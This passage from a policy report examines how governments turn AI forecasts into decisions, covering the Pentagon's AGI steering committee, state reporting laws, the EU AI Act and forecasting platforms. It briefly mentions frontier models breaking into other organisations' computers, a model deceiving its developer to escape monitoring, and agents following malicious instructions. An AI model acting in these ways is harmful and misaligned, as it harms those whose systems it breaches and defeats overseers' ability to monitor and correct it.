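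The explanations are compatible. Mythos best explains why the administration acted in the spring, and industry objections explain why it asked so little of companies. Neither fully explains why the summer's incidents, which involved real victims, led to less government action. The June order may have used up the administration's willingness to act. Another possibility is that Mythos threatened banks and government networks in general, while companies could describe each incident as a testing fault they had since corrected.

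### How far one case goes

The case shows that a government can act quickly on AI even while its leaders reject forecasts of AGI. This matters for officials elsewhere who assume they must win the argument about timelines before they can act.

This episode doesn't prove that governments generally wait for a demonstration before acting. Trump changed his mind about the same policy twice in a few weeks, and another president might have signed the first draft or signed neither. Nobody can know whether an order would have come without Mythos.

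This kind of danger also made a quick response easier. Engineers could verify it, banks with access to the Treasury secretary had a lot to lose, and the company that built the model chose to reveal what it could do. Officials would have no similar prompt to act if job losses built up over several years, or if a company secretly used a powerful model to speed up its own research.

METR's finding in November that progress at Anthropic had doubled in pace is a better test of whether forecasts can change White House policy, because it concerns what may happen next and no bank has lost anything from it. One possible response is a proposal that Americans for Responsible Innovation made in October to require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. This would give Washington a closer look at this kind of acceleration. If Clayton's task force adopts the proposal before automated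 research has caused an accident, the administration will have acted on a forecast of danger.

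## Which bodies and laws turn forecasts into decisions

Even with the disclosure rule that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed, officials would need a way to act on what they learnt. Turning a forecast into a decision takes four steps: someone makes the forecast, someone checks it, a person with authority receives it, and a response follows. All four happen at the Thames Barrier whenever a storm surge threatens London. Forecasters predict the height of the tide up to 36 hours ahead and compare the prediction with readings from the coast. The duty controller receives the result and closes the gates if the water will be too high, without first having to persuade a minister. No government has anything as complete for AI, though several bodies and laws cover some of the steps.

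### A Pentagon committee for AGI

The US Congress has ordered the Pentagon to make forecasts about AGI. The order is in section 1535 of the defence act for 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. Congress passes a defence act every year, and these acts contain most of the federal AI legislation passed since ChatGPT's release, according to *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026).

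The section told the secretary of defence to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it. The other members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services, four under secretaries (one of whom runs the budget) and the department's chief AI officer. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces the full text, which gives the committee six tasks:

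- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that exists, including AGI
- analyse the "forecasted trajectory" of models and technologies that could lead to AGI, over several time horizons
- assess how adversaries may use AI, and whether they are pursuing AGI
- work out how advanced AI in military networks would affect commanders
- develop a strategy that covers human control, money and staff, with measurable goals for budget decisions
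- prepare defences against adversaries' use of advanced AI

The committee must meet at least every three months. The deputy secretary must send Congress a report by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. The committee closes at the end of 2027, and the practitioners' median year for AGI is five years after 2027.

Forecasters usually struggle to reach someone with authority. This design handles that step well, because the people who commission the forecast also decide what the Pentagon buys. It is weaker on checking, because no outsider has to review the forecast before it reaches Congress. The law also doesn't require dates or probabilities, so the committee could describe trajectories that nobody could later score. The strategy must have measurable goals, but the law doesn't specify any event that would trigger a response.

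The members' seniority also has a drawback. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, point out that the committee has no staff or budget of its own and may meet only three or four times before the report is due. Its members may be tempted to hand the work to subordinates, who could write something that satisfies Congress and leave the hard disagreements for later. Basumallik and colleagues add that the Pentagon has used some such committees to make real progress on software and autonomous systems, while others mainly served to signal to Congress that something was happening.

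### What changed from the original bill

Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, had proposed the committee in July 2025. His bill, *S. 2604* (2025), differed from the final law in several ways.

| | Rounds's bill | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
| Definition of AGI | AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks | None |
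| Progress in AI | Analyse the "current trajectory" | Analyse the "forecasted trajectory" over several time horizons |
| Strategy | Adopt AGI, with ethical guardrails and new ways to fund it | Adopt, govern and oversee advanced AI, including ways for people to override it |
| Meetings | No schedule | At least every three months |
| Report and closing date | 31 January 2027 and 31 December 2027 | The same |

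Most of the changes improved the bill. Rounds asked the Pentagon to study where AI was heading, but the final law calls more plainly for a forecast and puts more emphasis on what could go wrong. Dropping the definition of AGI may cause trouble, because the law still uses the term. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* had to rely on IBM's explanation of it. The committee can now choose its own definition, and a strict one would let it report that AGI is a long way off without disagreeing with anyone about the facts.

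The committee's report is due 18 months after Rounds's bill. Even at the slower rate METR first estimated, the length of software tasks that AI can complete grows about sixfold in that time. The committee will exist for another 11 months after the deadline, but Congress did not require it to update its report during 2027. Basumallik and colleagues think this period could matter more than the report if members of Congress keep asking what the committee is doing.

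### Has it met?

By 30 June 2026, three months after the deadline, no public document showed that the Pentagon had set up the committee or that the committee had met, according to Basumallik and colleagues. The Pentagon doesn't have to announce either, so the committee may have met without the public knowing.

On 3 March, Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask for a staff briefing on the committee within 60 days. Axios' *Senator pitches Chinese AI questions in Hegseth letter* (2026) called the committee "nascent" at the time. The letter, which the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026) reproduces, suggests six areas of work, all about China. Banks asked how well the Pentagon can predict, before Chinese models are released, what they will do,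 what China's leaders think about AGI, and whether the United States could detect a secret data centre from its power use or chip supply. He also asked whether AI could become good enough at AI research to give one country a lasting lead.

Banks wrote that nobody knows whether progress will be fast or slow, and that the Pentagon should prepare for a variety of possibilities. This is a better basis for planning than most public statements by politicians because it doesn't depend on a date. His question about AI research also proved well chosen, since eight months later METR reported the speed-up at Anthropic, in San Francisco. But a committee that followed his list closely would look for the danger in China.

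Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, is a member of the committee by law. He testified to a House subcommittee on 14 May, six weeks after the deadline, but his *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) mentions neither the committee nor AGI. He described AI that had helped American forces strike more than 13,000 targets in a few weeks, and a chatbot platform with 1.2 million users. The hearing was about current programmes, so the omission doesn't prove that the committee was idle, but the testimony does show how much other work its members have.

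A committee like this can stop meeting for months, as an older Pentagon body did. The Responsible AI Working Council has coordinated the safe use of AI across the department since 2021. It did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still has no charter, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), which summarises a report by Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a set of tools for generative AI. Staff in four parts of the department said they had problems during the gap that the council could have helped with. The office behind the programme had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, as Oliverio (2026) also reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. The new committee may find it harder to meet than the council did,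 because its members are some of the busiest people in the building, while the council's were working-level staff for whom responsible AI was part of the job. The new committee's legal duty to meet every quarter may help.

In November the Pentagon renamed its chief AI office the Super Intelligence Office but said the office's mission had not changed, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

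### The AGI Preparedness Initiative

In June 2026 Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, proposed a much more ambitious amendment for the 2027 defence act. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would have created a permanent AGI Preparedness Initiative under the chief AI officer.

It covered more of the steps from forecast to decision than any other American proposal. A team of analysts would have tracked AI in China and other rival countries and estimated when each capability would arrive. Officials would have defined several levels of AGI by what a system can do, such as help build weapons, deceive people or improve itself. They would have run war games to see how such systems could cause a crisis, then written response plans for how the Pentagon would work with AI companies and the owners of large data centres. They would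 also have looked for gaps in the Pentagon's legal powers and staff.

Harrigan seems to have expected the problems that the auditors found in the older council. His text required yearly figures on how many posts the Pentagon had filled, and required at least half of the technical staff to have expert qualifications. Generals, admirals and senior civilians would have taken a course that included where AGI development is heading. The Pentagon would have had a year to work out how to use the findings in its military plans. But the text did not specify which test result or event would trigger a response plan. The initiative would also have studied a secure, Pentagon-led project to build AGI, an idea close to the "Manhattan Project" that many of the surveyed practitioners disliked.

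The House seems to have adopted the amendment with little discussion. The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* lists a Harrigan amendment that would require the chief AI officer to track Chinese AI and have "a strategy for preparedness to counter adversarial AI". This is very probably the same proposal, although the summary doesn't mention AGI. The House approved it by voice vote in a batch of 54 amendments that also included one on treatment for babies with flattened heads and one on LED lighting for Navy ships. The rules allowed up to 40 minutes of debate for the batch, about 44 seconds per amendment. Its adoption is therefore weak evidence that the House takes AGI seriously, and many members may not have known they were voting on it.

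The House passed its bill on 22 July, and on 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text negotiated between the two chambers. Harrigan had wanted his section at the end of the bill's list of research programmes. In the negotiated version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), that list has no such section, and the only item that names artificial intelligence is a trial of data security tools. This suggests that negotiators dropped the initiative, but they may have moved it to another part of the bill. The 2026 act put its AI sections in a title on cyberspace, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

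A smaller proposal was still under consideration in the autumn. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill that would create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI companies that work for the Pentagon. The bill would provide more information about models already in use, which is easier to agree on than a plan for models that don't exist yet.

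### Governments that test models

Testing bodies mostly work on the checking step. Britain set up the first one for frontier models in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its researchers test whether models can help people with dangerous chemistry, biology and hacking, how well models work without supervision, and how easily users can get round the safeguards. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the institute found that the length of hacking task a model can finish without help was doubling about every eight months. Models completed about half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024.

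An official can extend the trend in these measurements into a rough forecast, as forecasters do with METR's time horizon. If the trend continued, the length would grow eightfold in two years. The institute is not a regulator and tests models by agreement with the companies. It can tell ministers what it finds, but no law obliges them to act when a model reaches the next level.

The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, belongs to the Commerce Department and also relies on voluntary agreements. In 2025 it compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones and found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions. An agency could use this result to decide which model to buy today, but it has little bearing on what models will do in 2032. Under the June order, the director of the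 NSA, rather than the centre, decides which models are capable enough for early government access.

Section 1533 of the 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to build its own testing system, but the timetable is slow. A team has until June 2027 to finish a standard method for assessing AI models, and until January 2028, two years after the act became law, to apply it to the department's major AI systems. Basumallik and colleagues note that a system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, and that systems used purely for research don't count. The Pentagon's most powerful model might have only a few dozen users, in which case the team would not have to assess it. Unlike the steering committee, the team has to brief Congress within 30 days of each main milestone.

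### A report for everyone

The International AI Safety Report comes closer to forecasting than the testing bodies do, because it includes a range of scenarios for 2030. Governments commissioned it at the AI Safety Summit in 2023. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, more than 100 experts contribute, and about 30 countries nominate advisers. The first full report came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The organisers found that one report a year was too slow, so they published two shorter updates in between, in October and November 2025.

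The report's claims are well checked, because experts who disagree have to agree on the wording. It deliberately makes no policy recommendations, which probably helps it keep the support of governments with very different policies but also means that no minister has to accept or reject anything in it. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, by contrast, government delegates approve the summary of each major report line by line. This is slow and sometimes weakens the text, but a government finds it harder to dispute a sentence that its own delegate approved. A similar procedure for AI would take months, and the evidence would change in that time.

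### State laws that make companies report

California, New York and Illinois have laws that require AI companies to send information to the state. California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. The framework must include the thresholds the company uses to judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

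The state can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. In effect, this makes the threshold a company sets for itself legally binding. The advantage is that the legislature doesn't have to predict which abilities will matter in 2030. But the company chooses the threshold and does the measuring. METR's dispute with Anthropic over whether AI had doubled the pace of its research shows how much room for judgement that leaves.

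California also requires a company to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or to alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The company must also send the office summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months. These summaries could matter a lot if advanced AI arrives soon, because models may speed up AI research inside a company for months before the public can use them.

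The definition of an incident is narrow, though. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that catastrophe has become materially more likely. Nobody died when frontier models broke into other organisations' computers in the summer of 2026, and companies could plausibly argue that most of those cases fell outside the rule, even though a government would want such warnings.

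New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same revenue threshold as California's law and requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). An Illinois law that takes effect at the same time is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits address the biggest weakness of California's system, where companies check themselves.

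All three laws are much better for collecting information than for using it. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary of the incident reports each year, and another department must recommend updates to the law's definitions. The legislature doesn't have to vote on the recommendations, and no kind of incident requires the governor to act.

Congress has not yet passed such a law. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam used an accident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face as an informal trigger, pressing for a committee to take up the federal FRONTIER Act in September with new language on containing AI systems, according to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*. By contrast, on 29 September, the day of the White House's accord with the industry, the vice-president praised working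 with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

### How long the EU's AI Act took

The European Union's AI Act is the most complete AI law, and its history is the best available evidence of how long such a law takes. The European Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021.

| Date | What happened or will happen | Time since the proposal |
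|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | The act enters into force | 3 years 3 months |
| August 2025 | Developers of new general-purpose models have to follow rules | 4 years 3 months |
| August 2026 | The Commission can fine those developers | 5 years 3 months |
| December 2027 | Most rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, apply after a postponement | 6 years 7 months |
| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products apply after a postponement | 7 years 3 months |

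Many of the high-risk rules were originally due in August 2026. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, nine months before that deadline, partly because the technical standards that companies need to comply were not ready. The delay added 16 months to the lead time. The Environment Agency similarly found that it needed two or three times as long as planned to prepare new flood walls.

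If a government proposed a law in January 2027 and took as long as the EU did to regulate high-risk uses of AI, the law would apply from August 2033. Sixty-three percent of the surveyed practitioners gave an earlier year as their best guess for AGI. If the government moved as quickly as the EU did on general-purpose models, the law would apply from April 2031 and the government could enforce it a year later.

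The rules for general-purpose models took less time than these figures suggest. The original proposal had no separate rules for such models, and negotiators wrote most of the current ones after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Companies had to follow them two years and eight months after that release. Negotiators evidently worked faster because millions of people could try the product. They also saved time by adding the rules to a bill that was already halfway through the process, which is a practical argument for starting to legislate before anyone knows exactly what the law should contain.

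California moved even faster. Its legislature first considered a frontier AI law in February 2024, and after the governor vetoed that bill, a weaker successor, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. But SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish and report information, while the EU's rules for high-risk uses require them to change their products. The difference in speed therefore reflects how long each kind of duty takes to put in place more than how hard each legislature works.

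The AI Act also contains one of the few real triggers in AI law. If a company trains a model with more than 10²⁵ calculations, the act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. The company must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will reach it, so the notice can arrive before the model exists. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the Commission to a dangerous model below the threshold. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, which partly answers Dean Ball's objection that limits on computing power go out of date. It can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, but the act doesn't require it to.

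### Prediction platforms inside government

Governments can also make forecasts themselves. Britain opened an internal forecasting site, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020. A year later, The Economist reported that 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts on it. Participants estimate the chance of events such as an election result or a military clash, and the site scores their estimates once the outcome is known. This handles the first two steps with little effort, because everyone can see a poor forecaster's record.

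American intelligence agencies ran a classified prediction market from 2010 to 2020. It lost support and closed, even though its forecasts were at least competitive with those in the agencies' written reports. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) found that the market was more accurate. But the reports usually expressed probabilities in words, so the researchers had readers estimate the numbers those words implied, and some of the error attributed to the reports may have come from the readers' estimates. The psychologist David Mandel argued for this reason that it was too soon to say which method was better.

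Political opposition is one obstacle. In 2003 the Pentagon cancelled a planned market on events in the Middle East a day after two senators attacked it as betting on terrorism. Cosmic Bazaar avoids part of this problem because its participants compete to be accurate rather than to win money.

A more basic obstacle is that the questions a platform can score are rarely the ones an official has to decide. A platform can post a question about whether the best model will pass 1,000 hours on METR's benchmark by the end of 2027, but a minister has to decide whether to spend £200 million on a testing centre. Forecasters could estimate the chance of a serious AI accident with the centre and without it, but the government will either build it or not, so only one of the two estimates can be scored. Platforms also produce a number with little explanation, and a minister who has to defend a decision in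 parliament needs reasons. Analysts who write assessments for a living may also not welcome a rival that publishes scores for its forecasts.

These obstacles are less serious for AI than for most subjects. Anyone can check benchmark results, and many arrive within months. The practitioners' survey collected answers only once, but a government could use a platform to ask its own officials every quarter how long a task AI will be able to complete a year later. It would then learn whether they underestimate progress as badly as the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel did, and which officials do not.

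### Where the path breaks

The table follows each mechanism along the four steps.

| Mechanism | Forecast | Check | Who receives it | Response the government must make |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon steering committee | Required by law | No outside review | Pentagon leaders and Congress | None beyond the report |
| British and American testing bodies | Trends at most | Their own tests | Ministers and agencies | None |
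| International AI Safety Report | Scenarios to 2030 | Over 100 experts | About 30 governments | None |
| State laws | Companies' own risk assessments | Companies; in Illinois, auditors from 2028 | State agencies | Publish summaries in California |
| EU AI Act | Notice of large models in training | Commission and independent scientists | Commission | None fixed, but it can restrict a model |
| Cosmic Bazaar | Yes | Scores against real events | Analysts and officials | None |

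Forecasts most often fail to become decisions at the last step, when a government has to act on them. Every mechanism has someone to receive the information, and most have some way to check it, but none specifies in advance what a government must do when the news is bad. The practitioners described the same gap when they said that no institution has a procedure for acting on signs of lost control. The EU comes closest, because a company automatically takes on duties once its model crosses the threshold.

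Forecasting is the next weakest step, because hardly anyone in government, apart from the Pentagon's committee, has a duty to predict what models will do several years ahead. Governments learn from testing bodies and state laws about models that exist or are nearly finished. That may be enough for a measure that takes six months, but a measure that takes as long as the AI Act requires a longer forecast.

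Legislators have some reason to leave the government's response open. A fixed rule could force a government to act on a faulty test, or encourage companies to keep their models just below the threshold. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 has a compromise that would suit AI. An independent committee reports to parliament every year on whether the country is on course to meet its targets. The government can reject the committee's advice, but it has to publish a response by 15 October.

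The duty to respond has not guaranteed action. In 2024, 16 years after the act passed, the climate committee found credible plans for only a third of the emissions cuts that Britain needed by 2030. A yearly cycle would also be too slow for AI, where the government would need to reply within weeks. Perhaps a minister could be required to say, after each major test result, what the government will do, when the measure will be ready, and which result would change the plan.
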